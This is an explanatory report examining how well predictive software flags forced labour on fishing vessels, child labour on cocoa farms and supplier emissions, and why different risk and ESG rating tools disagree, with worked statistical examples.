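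Even these positives were not proven cases of forced labour. A report counted if it described at least one of the International Labour Organization's eleven indicators, such as isolation or withheld wages, and had some support, such as an eyewitness or an official investigation. Only four of the reports mentioned convictions and penalties. The researchers also had no ships they knew to be free of forced labour.

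The model recognised between 92% and 100% of the known positives, depending on the assumptions. It rated between 14% and 26% of the ships as high risk in at least one year, and between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on those high-risk ships. The researchers called the model a proof of concept and warned that it would produce both false alarms and false clearances. "We are not accusing any specific vessels," one of them, David Kroodsma, said in Axios' *Space data can be used to spot possible human rights abuses* (2020).

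In *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a 'proof of concept'*, Swartz and colleagues (2021) objected to the model's small dataset, assumptions and validation. They said the method built profiles from reported offenders and then searched for similar ships, and they worried that the results could misinform policy.

In *Reply to Swartz et al*, McDonald, Costello and colleagues answered that they had spent more than a year collecting public reports and had searched for a list of ships free of forced labour but found none. They had tested the model by tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used to check predictions from a model trained on the other nine. Average recall was 92%. They said that they were trying to predict forced labour, not explain its causes, and agreed that the model needed further validation and checks for bias.

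The reply deals reasonably well with the size of the dataset, since the researchers could not use reports that didn't exist, but it is less convincing on validation. Cross-validation showed that the model could recognise reported cases it had not seen before. However, recall alone doesn't show whether a model can tell violators from clean ships, because a program that flagged every ship would have a recall of 100%. Without ships known to be clean, the researchers could not measure specificity, so they could not say how many of their high-risk ships were false alarms.

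### Learning from known cases and unknown ones

Joo, McDonald and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model with more data in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries*. They collected 358 reported cases from sources in eleven languages and could match 72 of them to AIS data for the right year. They also added a fourth type of ship, the purse seiner, which closes a net around a school of fish. Another 107,256 vessel-years had no label, meaning nobody had either reported forced labour on those ships or ruled it out.

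An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, here ships with forced labour and ships without it. If the researchers had simply counted every unlabelled ship as clean, the model would have learned to clear violators that nobody had caught. They used a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which works as follows:

1. They divided the vessel-years into five groups and kept all the cases from one news report in the same group. Ships in the same report often move alike, so training on one and testing on another would have flattered the model. They trained on four groups, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each group had served as the test.
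2. From the training groups they took the known positives and an equal number of unlabelled vessel-years, chosen at random. A random forest learned to tell the two sets apart. They did this with ten different random draws. Each draw probably contained some undetected violators, but averaging over many draws limits the effect of any one of them.
3. Each forest gave every vessel-year in the test group a score from 0 to 1. They ran the whole procedure from three random starting points, which produced 30 scores for each case, and took the average.
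4. They estimated the largest share of the unlabelled vessel-years that could be positive.
5. They set the threshold so that the model would flag about that share.

The fourth step needs some mathematics. Call the unknown share of violators α. The scores of the unlabelled ships are then a mixture:

fᵤ = αfₚ + (1 − α)fₙ

where fᵤ is the distribution of scores among unlabelled ships, fₚ the distribution among violators and fₙ the distribution among harmless ships. The researchers could observe fᵤ and could estimate fₚ from the reported cases, but they had no way to observe fₙ. They did know that fₙ can't be negative, so αfₚ can never be larger than fᵤ. Suppose that half of the known violators score between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 14% of the unlabelled ships do. Then half of α can be at most 14%, so α can be at most 28%.

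With the real data and a more elaborate version of this argument, Joo and colleagues also arrived at an upper limit of 28%. They set the model's threshold so that it would flag about that share of vessel-years, so the figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of how common forced labour is. The true share could be much lower, but it could also be higher, because the argument depends on reported violators being typical of unreported ones.

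### What the 98% is worth

The rebuilt model recognised 89% of the reported cases. Joo and colleagues also tested it on AIS data from 53 ships that they had kept out of the training data. Government inspectors had certified these ships as meeting international standards for work in fishing, and the first study had no comparable data. The model correctly cleared 52 of the 53 ships (98%).

That sounds like the missing specificity, but all 53 ships were trawlers registered outside Asia. The results by type of ship show why this matters:

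| Type of ship | Known positives recognised | Share of all vessel-years flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 40 of 40 | 79% |
| Squid jiggers | 14 of 14 | 93% |
| Purse seiners | 5 of 7 | 63% |
| Trawlers | 5 of 11 | 6% |
| **All** | **64 of 72** | **28%** |

The model rarely flags trawlers. Flagging 6% of them at random would have cleared about 50 of the 53 certified ships, so clearing 52 is only slightly better than chance. Recall was also weakest for trawlers, with more than half of the reported cases missed. Longliners and squid jiggers receive three-quarters of the flags, but there were no certified ships of either type to test for false alarms. The certificates are also imperfect evidence, because inspectors usually visit once, in port, and can't vouch for what happens at sea.

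Even without knowing the base rate, we can calculate how many times more likely a flagged supplier is to be a violator than one chosen at random, by dividing recall by the share of suppliers flagged. For the clothing company this is 80% ÷ 11.4%, or seven times. For longliners it is only about 1.3 times, and for squid jiggers less than 1.1, so a port inspector learns little from a flag on a squid jigger beyond the type of ship. For trawlers it is about eight times. The model misses many abusive trawlers, but its flags seem more informative for trawlers than anywhere else, though with only 11 known cases this could be luck.

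The share of flags that are correct still depends on how common forced labour is, which is unknown. If forced labour occurred in 5% of vessel-years and the model were as good at recognising unreported cases as reported ones, about 16% of its flags would be correct. At 20% of vessel-years, about 64% would be.

The model also attaches a confidence level to each prediction, and 94% of the predictions have a confidence above 80%. This level measures how consistently a ship's 30 scores fall on the same side of the threshold. It doesn't mean that at least 80% of those predictions are right, though a buyer could easily read it that way. Thirty forests trained on the same unrepresentative reports can all make the same mistake, and Joo and colleagues themselves point out that a confident model can be wrong.

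They also checked whether the model treated Asian ships differently, since these made up 82% of the reported cases. Recall was similar, at 88% for Asian ships and 92% for the rest, which is mildly reassuring. But they couldn't check whether harmless Asian ships get more false alarms, because no Asian ship had a certificate.

The next step is to inspect flagged and unflagged ships and compare the results. The *Forced Labor at Sea* project page of Global Fishing Watch, the organisation behind the tracking data, describes plans to give the model's output to port authorities and learn from what their inspectors find. The page reports no inspection results, and nobody seems to have published a field test since. Joo and colleagues recommend the model as one source of information for inspectors who can't board every ship. They advise against using it as evidence in court or to predict future abuse.

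### Violations turn up where people look

Records of violations exist only for ships or suppliers that somebody examined, and examiners rarely choose them at random. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The fishing reports came from journalists and campaigners who followed their own contacts and interests, and the researchers could find only those in languages they searched. McDonald and colleagues warned that their model might overstate the risk for the kinds of ship that appear often in such reports and understate it for others.

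Trawlers may be an example. They account for 70% of the vessel-years in the rebuilt model but only 15% of the known positives. Joo and colleagues suggest that work on trawlers may really be safer, because the ships stay closer to shore and visit port more often, giving crews more chances to escape. Another possible explanation is that fewer reporters have investigated trawlers. *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (2022), which combined experts' assessments with tracking data from more than 8.7 million fishing trips, gives some reason to suspect this. According to Joo and colleagues, it found that trawling was an important predictor of whether a port was likely to receive ships with labour abuse. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, since one rates ships and the other ports, but together they make the low risk scores for trawlers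 harder to trust.

Scoring models trained on audits can overstate the risk of suppliers in heavily audited countries. A company sends auditors mostly to countries it already considers risky, so its files contain many violations from those countries and few from anywhere else. Testing the model on audit records held back from training doesn't reveal this bias, because those records come from the same countries.

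The bias can grow or become permanent if the company uses the model to choose its next audits. Suppose the clothing company buys from two regions, North and South, each with 1,000 factories, 10% of which break the law. For historical reasons, the company audits 80 factories in the North and 20 in the South, and finds 8 violators in the North and 2 in the South. Its software then divides next year's audits in proportion to the violations found, so the North gets 80 again and the South 20. After five years of auditing new factories, the company has recorded 40 violators in the North and 10 in the South. Each year's data has made the North look four times as dangerous, even though the two regions have the same violation rate.

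If the software instead sent all the auditors to the region with the most violations, audits in the South would stop after the first year. The company would never find the other 98 violators there.

An analyst could spot the mistake by dividing violations by audits, which gives 10% in both regions. But a model that counts every unaudited factory as having no violations would calculate rates of 40 in 1,000 for the North and 10 in 1,000 for the South, and would rate the South as safer.

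A supplier's contacts can create a similar feedback loop. Both fishing models count a ship's meetings at sea with other ships reported for forced labour, so a single report can raise the score of every ship that met the accused one. If inspectors then board those ships first, they will find more cases in the same network and fewer elsewhere.

Joo and colleagues propose a solution borrowed from a family of algorithms called multi-armed bandits. Inspectors would spend part of their time on the ships with the highest scores, to catch offenders, and part on ships chosen at random, to find out what the model misses. The random inspections would catch fewer offenders per visit, which makes them hard to justify on a tight budget. McDonald and colleagues add that random inspections at sea would be expensive and could put both inspectors and crews at risk. A clothing company has less reason to avoid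 random inspections, since its auditors can reach most factories by road.

### Child labour on cocoa farms

Selective labels are much less of a problem if researchers survey everyone in a sample, whatever the model predicted. Brüderle (2020) did this for cocoa farms in Ghana in *Predicting child labour risk at household level*, a study for the International Cocoa Initiative (ICI) with funding from the Swiss government and Nestlé's cocoa programme.

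Programmes against child labour often send someone to visit every farming household in a cooperative, which is slow and costly. Brüderle wanted to know whether cooperatives could use data they already hold to choose which households to visit first. She used a national survey from 2013/14 to build a logistic regression, a formula that turns several factors into a probability between 0 and 1. The factors included the farmer's age and education, the number of children in the household, the size of the cocoa plot and the use of pesticides. She then applied the formula to 1,541 children in 705 other households and compared its predictions with the findings of a new survey of those households.

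The first version flagged 60% of the children who were doing hazardous work and 61% of those who weren't, so its flags didn't help tell the two groups apart. A version that also used each child's age and sex flagged 58% of the children doing hazardous work and 37% of the others. A version that predicted long working hours, instead of any hazardous work, flagged 64% of the children who worked long hours and 36% of those who didn't.

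These results are modest, but Brüderle calculated that the improved model could cut the cost of monitoring by 20% if 46% of children were in hazardous work. At that base rate, about 57% of the flagged children would be in hazardous work, so a monitor would need roughly 20% fewer visits for each case found. However, a programme that visited only the flagged children would miss 42% of the cases, so the model is most useful where monitors can't reach every household anyway.

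The cocoa model is a far weaker test than the invented one in the clothing company example, yet 57% of its flags would be correct, against 14%. The whole difference comes from how common the harm is. For the same reason, the model would become less precise as a programme reduced child labour. Tony's Open Chain, a cocoa sourcing initiative, reports in its *Impact Report 2024/25* that child labour is at 4% in the cooperatives that have worked with it longest. If that were the base rate, only about 6% of the model's flags would be correct.

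Later models may be much better. ICI says the most successful ones correctly predict child labour in more than 95% of cases, but that figure is hard to interpret without their false alarm rate. ICI also describes a project that used a risk model to find vulnerable children who weren't yet working, so they could get support too. In such a programme, a false alarm might only mean that a family gets help it didn't strictly need.

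### What vendors publish

The risk model for Ghana's cocoa farmers has been tested more openly than the software many companies pay for. &Wider's *Risk Assessment Prediction Tool*, for instance, uses AI and data from workers to predict human rights risks for suppliers, sourcing regions and products. On its page, the vendor says the tool shows which suppliers need attention and how to act before risks escalate. The page gives no recall, specificity or precision, and doesn't describe any comparison of the predictions with conditions at the suppliers. &Wider may have such figures and share them with customers, and other vendors may publish more.

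Even a vendor that wanted to publish a precision figure would have to choose a base rate of violations, and that rate differs across its customers' supplier lists. It could more usefully report recall and specificity for each type of harm, how it determined which suppliers were violators, and what share of a typical supplier list the tool flags. A buyer could then work out the precision for its own suppliers.

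### What ordinary inspections miss

The alternative to software is often no inspection at all. The International Labour Organization (ILO) handbook *Towards freedom at sea* (2023) notes that labour inspection often doesn't extend to fishing vessels. An ILO review had found no widely used tools for detecting forced labour on them. The handbook cites an estimate of 128,000 fishers in forced labour worldwide, which it says is likely a serious undercount. A port authority with no other information might reasonably prefer a weak model to choosing which ships to inspect by habit, and McDonald and colleagues point out that expert judgment has biases too.

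In-person visits also miss cases. Tony's Open Chain says it can't guarantee it has found every child in child labour, because its local monitors don't reach every household each year and may overlook cases when they do. In factory audits, falsified records can also hide violations.

Audits that miss violators also distort the software's measured accuracy. Suppose the clothing company audits all 228 flagged suppliers, but its auditors recognise forced labour only half the time. They confirm 16 of the 32 violators and pass the other 16. The company's records then show 16 correct flags out of 228, a precision of 7%, when the true figure is 14%.

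## Can estimated emissions show which supplier is cleaner?

Every factory causes some greenhouse gas emissions. A buyer who wants the cleaner of two suppliers therefore needs to know how much each one emits. Many suppliers have never worked this out for the product on offer, so the buyer's software estimates it.

These emissions are part of the buyer's Scope 3 emissions, the greenhouse gases released in its value chain outside its own operations and purchased energy. For the clothing company, they include emissions from growing cotton, weaving cloth and sewing jackets. *Supply chain emission estimation using large language models* (Jain, Padmanaban and colleagues, 2023) puts Scope 3 at 80% or more of a typical company's total emissions.

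### Three ways to estimate a purchase

Most estimates rely on an emission factor, the average emissions from a kind of product per unit of money, weight or activity. Emissions are usually measured in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. All kilograms of emissions below are in this unit.

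The most widely used rules for counting corporate emissions come from the GHG Protocol, a partnership of companies, campaign groups and governments. GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2013) includes these three methods:

Spend-based: E = money spent × average emissions per euro

Physical: E = quantity bought × average emissions per kilogram or piece

Supplier-specific: E = quantity bought × the supplier's own emissions per kilogram or piece

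In each case E is the emissions from one purchase, and the buyer adds up all its purchases to get a total.

The factors for the spend-based method come from economic models that divide a country's emissions among its industries by tracing the trade between them. For example, a model might give paper mills a factor of 1,520 tonnes of emissions per million dollars of revenue. The factors for the physical method usually come from databases that add up the energy, materials and emissions of a particular process, such as growing pears.

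The first two methods can give very different answers. *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI* (Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the spend-based method with a two-dollar pear. An American model gives fruit and nut farming 0.5 kg of emissions per dollar, so the pear comes to 1 kg. A database also cited in the paper gives 0.31 kg per kilogram of Chinese pears. If the pear weighs 200 grams, it comes to about 0.06 kg, one-sixteenth as much. The factors cover different countries, and any shop markup in the two dollars inflates the first figure, but a buyer's software could use either factor.

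### How the cheaper supplier comes to look cleaner

Suppose two suppliers offer the same 9 kg metal part, supplier A for 100 euros and supplier B for 120. The average factor for the sector is 0.5 kg of emissions per euro, and the average factor by weight is 5 kg of emissions per kilogram. Both suppliers have measured their emissions properly.

| Method | Supplier A | Supplier B | Which looks cleaner? |
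|---|---|---|---|
| Spend-based | 100 × 0.5 = 50 kg | 120 × 0.5 = 60 kg | A |
| Physical | 9 × 5 = 45 kg | 9 × 5 = 45 kg | Neither |
| Supplier-specific (measured) | 55 kg | 35 kg | B |

The spend-based method reverses the ranking. If the buyer moved an order for 10,000 parts from B to A, it would report a 100-tonne cut in emissions, but real emissions would rise by 200 tonnes.

For two bids in the same product category, the spend-based method always ranks the cheaper one as cleaner, because price is the only thing that differs in the calculation. This can distort the rankings produced by software that scores bids on several criteria. If a buyer gives price 40% of the marks and emissions 20%, and estimates emissions from spending, price in effect decides 60% of the marks.

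The estimates also don't reflect what a supplier does to reduce its emissions. Suppose B switches to cleaner electricity, cuts its emissions from 35 kg to 25 kg a part, and raises its price to 125 euros to pay for it. Its estimated emissions rise from 60 kg to 62.5 kg. If A gives a 10% discount and changes nothing else, its estimate falls from 50 kg to 45 kg. B's improvement would count only when somebody updated the sector average, which would lower A's estimate by the same percentage. The GHG Protocol lists both problems among the disadvantages of such models.

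The physical method removes price from the calculation. It would give a lower estimate for a part that used less metal, and it could separate recycled from newly smelted metal if the database had a factor for each. But it can't distinguish between two factories that make identical parts, one using coal power and the other wind power.

### Supplier data can be wrong as well

Only B's own data can show its advantage, but supplier data isn't always better than an average. One reason is that many suppliers know only their company's total emissions and must allocate a share to each product, often by revenue.

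A hypothetical supplier earns 20 million euros from metal parts and 80 million from consulting. It emits 10,000 tonnes, of which 9,000 come from the parts business. Dividing its total emissions by its total revenue gives 0.1 kg per euro, so a 100-euro part appears to cause 10 kg of emissions. The figures for the parts business alone give 45 kg. A competitor that made only parts, in the same way, would look more than four times as dirty.

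A figure can also contain much less supplier data than a buyer would expect from its label. The GHG Protocol describes a hybrid method, which combines a supplier's data with averages for the rest of the chain. In its invented example, a company buys 12,000 T-shirts from a supplier that has data on its own energy use and waste. These account for 3,050 kg of the 70,250 kg of estimated emissions, or about 4%, and the rest comes from an average factor for T-shirts. If the supplier halved its energy emissions, the total would fall by only 2%. The estimate may fairly reflect where a T-shirt's emissions arise, but the buyer can't use it to tell whether this supplier uses cleaner cotton than its competitors.

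Simple mistakes are another risk. In a fuller version of the T-shirt example, the official guidance gives the total of four transport figures as 20,500 kg, but they add up to 205,000 kg. A supplier's spreadsheet could contain similar errors, so a buyer has good reason to check it.

Two suppliers may also report their footprints honestly but cover different stages of production. If supplier A counts emissions from the mine onwards and supplier B counts only those from its own factory, B can look cleaner even if it isn't. The guidance advises buyers to ask suppliers how they calculated a figure, how much of it rests on primary data (data from the actual activities in the supply chain) and whether anyone has verified it.

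### Matching purchases to factors with AI

To use average factors, a buyer has to choose one for every item it buys, and a large company may buy tens of thousands of different items. Balaji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, began their project after seeing specialists spend weeks on this work, much of which software can now do.

In an early attempt, Jain and colleagues at IBM wrote about 18,000 sample descriptions of expenses, covering 66 broad classes of goods and services from an American spend-based model, and trained existing language models to assign a class to each description. On 1,859 test descriptions, the best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87%. Older text-classification methods scored 69% and 72%, and language models without the extra training scored only 28% to 44%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the trained model did as well as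 an expert, but their results tables don't include an expert's score.

The IBM test was also easier than the real task because its descriptions were tidy phrases such as "Farm crop packaging materials cost". Balaji and colleagues found a wrench listed in real procurement data as "FAC.WRC.OAL0508IN9.GRU - Combina o chave". Simple text matching can go badly wrong even with a clear name. For the query "macbook", one program rated the fruit "apple" as a close match.

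Their own system, Parakeet, works in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the purchase record as a plain description, for example "a combination wrench for use in warehouses".
2. A second program turns the description into a list of numbers and finds the ten emission factors whose descriptions have the most similar numbers.
3. The language model picks one of the ten and writes a short justification, which a person can check.

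Across several real datasets, Parakeet's first choice was correct 86.9% of the time on average, and the correct factor was among its ten suggestions 93.1% of the time. A person who reviews the ten can fix some mistakes, but in about 7% of cases the right factor isn't on the list. Sometimes the database doesn't contain a right factor. The one with the Chinese pears, for example, has no entry for plums, so the program should report that it found no match.

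Companies report higher scores for newer products. In its announcement *Just launched*, Watershed, which sells carbon accounting software, reports that 98.9% of its tool's matches on the Parakeet test were "defensible". It also says its scientists found places where the test's answer key could be better, which is quite plausible, since several emission factors may suit one item. But "defensible" sounds like a looser standard than "correct", so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

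These scores measure whether the software chose the factor a person would have chosen, not whether the resulting estimate is close to the supplier's real emissions. In the IBM scheme, a single class covers food, drinks and tobacco products, so even a perfect matching program would give a brewery and a cigarette factory the same emissions per dollar. It would also give all forty jacket factories the same factor. The scores also usually count each item equally, although a wrong factor for cloth would distort the clothing company's total far more than a wrong factor for staplers.

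*Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems* (2025) comes closer to what buyers need. The project looked for validated product footprints to test AI systems against, as well as matches validated by experts.

### Predicting emissions that nobody has reported

Machine learning can also predict a company's emissions without looking at individual purchases. A model learns from companies that report their emissions and then estimates those of companies that don't.

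Quyen Nguyen, Ivan Diaz-Rainey and Duminda Kuruppuarachchi published an early model of this kind in 2021. It used information such as a company's size, business model and energy use, according to *Engineering Carbon Credits Towards A Responsible FinTech Era* (2025). Jain and colleagues describe two later studies. George Serafeim and Gladys Velez Caicedo predicted Scope 3 emissions from a company's financial statements, industry, and direct and energy-related emissions. Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and others then examined how much Scope 3 figures differ between data providers and how well machine learning can predict them.

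Nguyen and Diaz-Rainey's first model was meant for investors assessing climate risk. An investor with shares in 500 companies can tolerate large errors in individual estimates if they roughly cancel out across the portfolio, but a buyer choosing between two suppliers can't rely on errors cancelling out.

Recent results are still modest. *Scope3Trace* (2026) reports a model that predicts total Scope 3 emissions mainly from data about buildings, such as floor area, location, use and energy. Its R² was 0.46. R² compares a model's errors with those from guessing the average every time:

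R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. With an R² of 0.46, the model's typical error is √0.54, or about 73%, of the error from guessing the average. Much of such models' accuracy probably comes from differences in company size and industry. Two bidders for the same contract may be similar in both size and industry, which would leave the model little basis for estimating which one emits less.

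*Scope3Trace* compares its result of 0.46 with commercial providers' Scope 3 figures for the same companies, which have correlations with one another as low as 0.22. That makes 0.46 look better, but it also raises doubts about the figures researchers treat as correct. *GHGbench* (2026) offers 18,763 yearly Scope 3 records as a common test for prediction models, which will make them easier to compare. But companies often calculate the Scope 3 figures they report by multiplying spending by average emission factors, so a model could score well by learning to reproduce that calculation, including its bias towards cheap suppliers.

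### Large categories and close bids

Average factors are much better at showing which parts of a company's purchasing cause the most emissions. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* recommends using rough estimates to rank activities by emissions, so that a company knows where to collect better data. In a sample ledger that Jain and colleagues analysed, utilities caused very high emissions for the money spent, while cleaning and professional services caused relatively low ones, a difference that spending figures alone would not have shown.

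Rough estimates can show which of two sources emits more if the gap between them is large enough. If each estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of k, the larger estimate is certain to belong to the larger source only when it is more than k² times the smaller one. For example, if the clothing company's estimates are 40,000 tonnes for cloth and 800 tonnes for office supplies, the first is 50 times the second. Both could be wrong by a factor of seven, and cloth would still be the larger source.

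The spend-based estimates for suppliers A and B were 50 kg and 60 kg, a ratio of 1.2. The ranking would be reliable only if both estimates were within about 10% of the true values, but B's was 71% too high. An error in the sector's factor affects both estimates equally, so it doesn't change their order. Errors that can change the order come from differences between the two factories, which the sector average leaves out.

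### What the GHG Protocol wants to change

The GHG Protocol is revising its rules, partly because of complaints about poor Scope 3 data. Its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) sets out a plan to combine its separate corporate standards into one, jointly with the standards organisation ISO. The GHG Protocol expects to publish a draft for public comment in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028.

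GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) describes the working group's proposals as of March 2026, all of which could still change. The most important proposal for sourcing would require companies to split their reported Scope 3 emissions by type of data, with spend-based estimates on a separate line. Readers could then see how much of a claimed reduction rests on spending figures. The working group is still discussing how to define the types. At least one option would let companies label some or all of their emissions "unclassified" if they cannot or will not split them, and readers would learn little if many companies did so.

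A second proposal would let buyers assign a share of a supplier's total emissions to their purchase only if emissions are fairly uniform across the supplier's business. Buyers could no longer do this for a company like the one that sells both metal parts and consulting. The proposal had 91% support in the working group's vote.

Other proposals on data quality are only recommendations, for instance that companies set a goal for the share of their emissions they calculate from specific data, and targets for improving it. The group considered compulsory minimum shares and a system of quality scores, but chose neither. The draft doesn't ban the spend-based method.

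Companies would have to report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions, and they could use quick, rough estimates to show that the emissions they left out were less than 5%. This is a sensible use of such estimates because the company only needs to know that the omitted emissions are small.

The new categories would apply to a company's own emissions report, not to the bids it receives, but a buyer can already ask bidders for the same breakdown. In the example of A and B, the breakdown would show that the 50 kg and 60 kg were both spend-based.

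### Rough estimates now or better data later

Many practitioners argue that companies shouldn't wait for good data. Meta's *Scope 3 GHG Accounting Training* tells companies to start with a rough assessment of the whole value chain. Collecting data from thousands of suppliers takes years, while every company already knows what it spends. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large buyers had tried hard to get suppliers' own data but made no notable progress. A company that waited for that data might do nothing about its largest sources of emissions in the meantime.

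The argument is convincing for finding those sources, but its assumption that better data will follow is weak. The GHG Protocol says that many companies do not consistently improve their data after their first report. Suppliers also have less reason to invest in measurement or cleaner production if neither affects their customers' estimates.

The argument is much weaker for choosing between bidders, because the buyer doesn't need measured data from everyone. The clothing company could use average factors to find that cloth is its largest source of emissions, then ask the two or three finalists for a cloth contract to provide product-level figures. A small mill may not have anyone who can calculate a footprint, so the buyer might have to help or accept simpler evidence such as energy bills. If the finalists can't provide comparable evidence, the company would do better to leave emissions out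 of that comparison, since a spend-based figure would only count the price a second time.

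## Why do tools disagree, and can a buyer see the reasons?

A buyer who doubts a supplier's score can get a second one from another vendor, but the two may not match. Investors have the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings six agencies gave the same 924 listed companies in 2014.

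They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means that two agencies' scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that one agency's scores are no guide to the other's. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, have a correlation of 0.99.

If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two agencies put two randomly chosen companies in the same order is

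½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

where ρ is the correlation. For the average pair of ESG agencies this comes to 68%, compared with 95% for credit ratings and 50% for tossing a coin. On social matters, which include working conditions, the average correlation was only 0.42, which gives 64%. Agencies rarely reached opposite verdicts on a company, but Berg and colleagues found it hard to tell the leaders from the average performers.

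### Scope, measurement and weights

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in scope, measurement and weights. Scope is what an agency assesses. For example, only three of the six agencies had an indicator specifically for child labour, and only two had one for unions. Measurement is how an agency assesses each item. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases workers have brought. Weights are how much each item counts towards the total.

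To separate the three sources of disagreement, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

A similar calculation works for the jacket factory. Suppose the clothing company buys a second tool, B, to check tool A. Tool B uses phone surveys of workers about conditions instead of the factory's questionnaire. It leaves out press coverage but includes the share of migrant workers, who are often easier to exploit.

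| Input | Tool A: weight × value | Tool B: weight × value | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Sector | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Working conditions | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | +0.18 |
| Media | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Not used | −0.02 |
| Migrant workers | Not used | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | +0.16 |
| **Score** | **0.41** | **0.66** | **+0.25** |

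With the threshold at 0.50, the factory passes under tool A but needs an audit under tool B. The two inputs that only one tool uses account for 0.14 of the gap between the scores. The tools also assign working conditions different values and weights. At the average of the two weights, 0.35, the difference in values accounts for another 0.14. The remaining −0.03 comes from differences in weights, which here bring the scores slightly closer together.

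If the vendors agreed on weights, the gap would grow. Berg and colleagues conclude that aligning the weights would achieve little for the investor ratings, too. Differences in measurement are harder to fix, because agencies disagree even on matters of public record. Anyone can look up whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board, but the agencies' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. On indigenous rights, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

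The exact percentages depend partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between agencies and counted all the disagreement as scope. But a second classification, based on an accounting standards body's categories, gave consistent results, as did 2017 data for five of the agencies.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others. After they controlled for the company and category being scored, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. If supplier tools have the same tendency, good marks from one vendor for both wages and safety are weaker evidence than they look, because both may reflect one general impression of the factory.

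### Two tools for one supplier list

These figures don't show how often two supplier tools would disagree, because the agencies rated large listed companies, which publish a lot about themselves. Tools that score small workshops have more gaps in their data, and each can fill them differently, so they might disagree more. But many of them start from similar country and sector statistics, so they might instead disagree less. In that case, a matching score from a second tool would give the buyer little new information.

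A company with two tools can measure the disagreement on its own supplier list, but it still has to decide what to do about it. Take the 2,000 suppliers again, 40 of which use forced labour, and suppose that each tool has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Rule | Violators flagged | Harmless suppliers flagged | Precision |
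|---|---|---|---|
| One tool only | 32 | 196 | 14% |
| Either tool flags | 38 | 372 | 9% |
| Both tools flag | 26 | 20 | 57% |

Flagging a supplier if either tool flags it suits a minor first step, such as a phone call, because this rule misses only two violators. Waiting for both tools to agree makes more sense before a major step, but it misses 14 violators. Real tools won't make fully independent mistakes. If both accept the same false certificate, the second tool adds nothing for that supplier. The worst policy would be to use whichever score is more convenient, which a buyer in a hurry might do without noticing.

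Regulators could make ratings agree by imposing a standard method, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings. They argue that it would entrench an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also find that existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise, though their evidence concerns stock returns, not conditions in factories.

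### Secret methods and complicated models

A buyer may struggle to find out why two tools disagree because a vendor keeps its method secret, the model is too complicated for anyone to follow, or the score depends on a value judgment that looks like a measurement. Even if the vendor published its method, the model could still be too complicated to follow and the value judgment could still be wrong.

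Vendors have understandable reasons to keep their formulas secret. A competitor could copy a published formula, and a supplier could use it to find the cheapest way to improve its score. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from tracing a mistake, as NomoGaia found with the "good" rating it says Hoshine received.

A buyer may be able to work out a tool's secret weights. With access to the agencies' ratings and indicators, Berg and colleagues built simple weighted sums that explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings. A buyer could calculate the weights of a four-input index like tool A exactly if it knew the inputs and scores of four sufficiently different suppliers. It still wouldn't know how the vendor had arrived at the inputs, and differences in how agencies measured theirs were the largest source of disagreement among the investor ratings.

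Even full access to a complicated model may not help much. Someone with the whole program behind the rebuilt fishing model, for example, could follow every branch of every tree in its random forests and still have no short explanation of why one ship scored higher than another.

### Value judgments that look like measurements

Suppose a tool rates the severity of each abuse from 1 to 10 and multiplies that rating by the number of workers affected. A factory that holds the passports of 10 migrant workers, an abuse rated 10, scores 10 × 10 = 100. Another factory underpays 1,000 workers for overtime, an abuse rated 2, so it scores 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 and is audited first. A tool that ranked by severity alone would put the first factory on top. More data wouldn't settle which ranking is right, because the question is whether a grave harm to a few people matters more than a lesser harm to many.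 The buyer sees only the final scores, so can't tell how the developers answered that question.

Galit Sarfaty, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, argues that technology firms now make many such choices for their customers. Her CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026), summarises a longer article based on interviews with technology firms, consultants and human rights advocates, and on case studies of two providers, Sayari and Assent. She argues that a firm helps to interpret the legal idea of due diligence when its software determines what counts as a human rights risk, how severe it is and which risks take priority. In her view, this hands the interpretation to private companies with proprietary models, privatises human rights and gives less weight to consulting the people affected.

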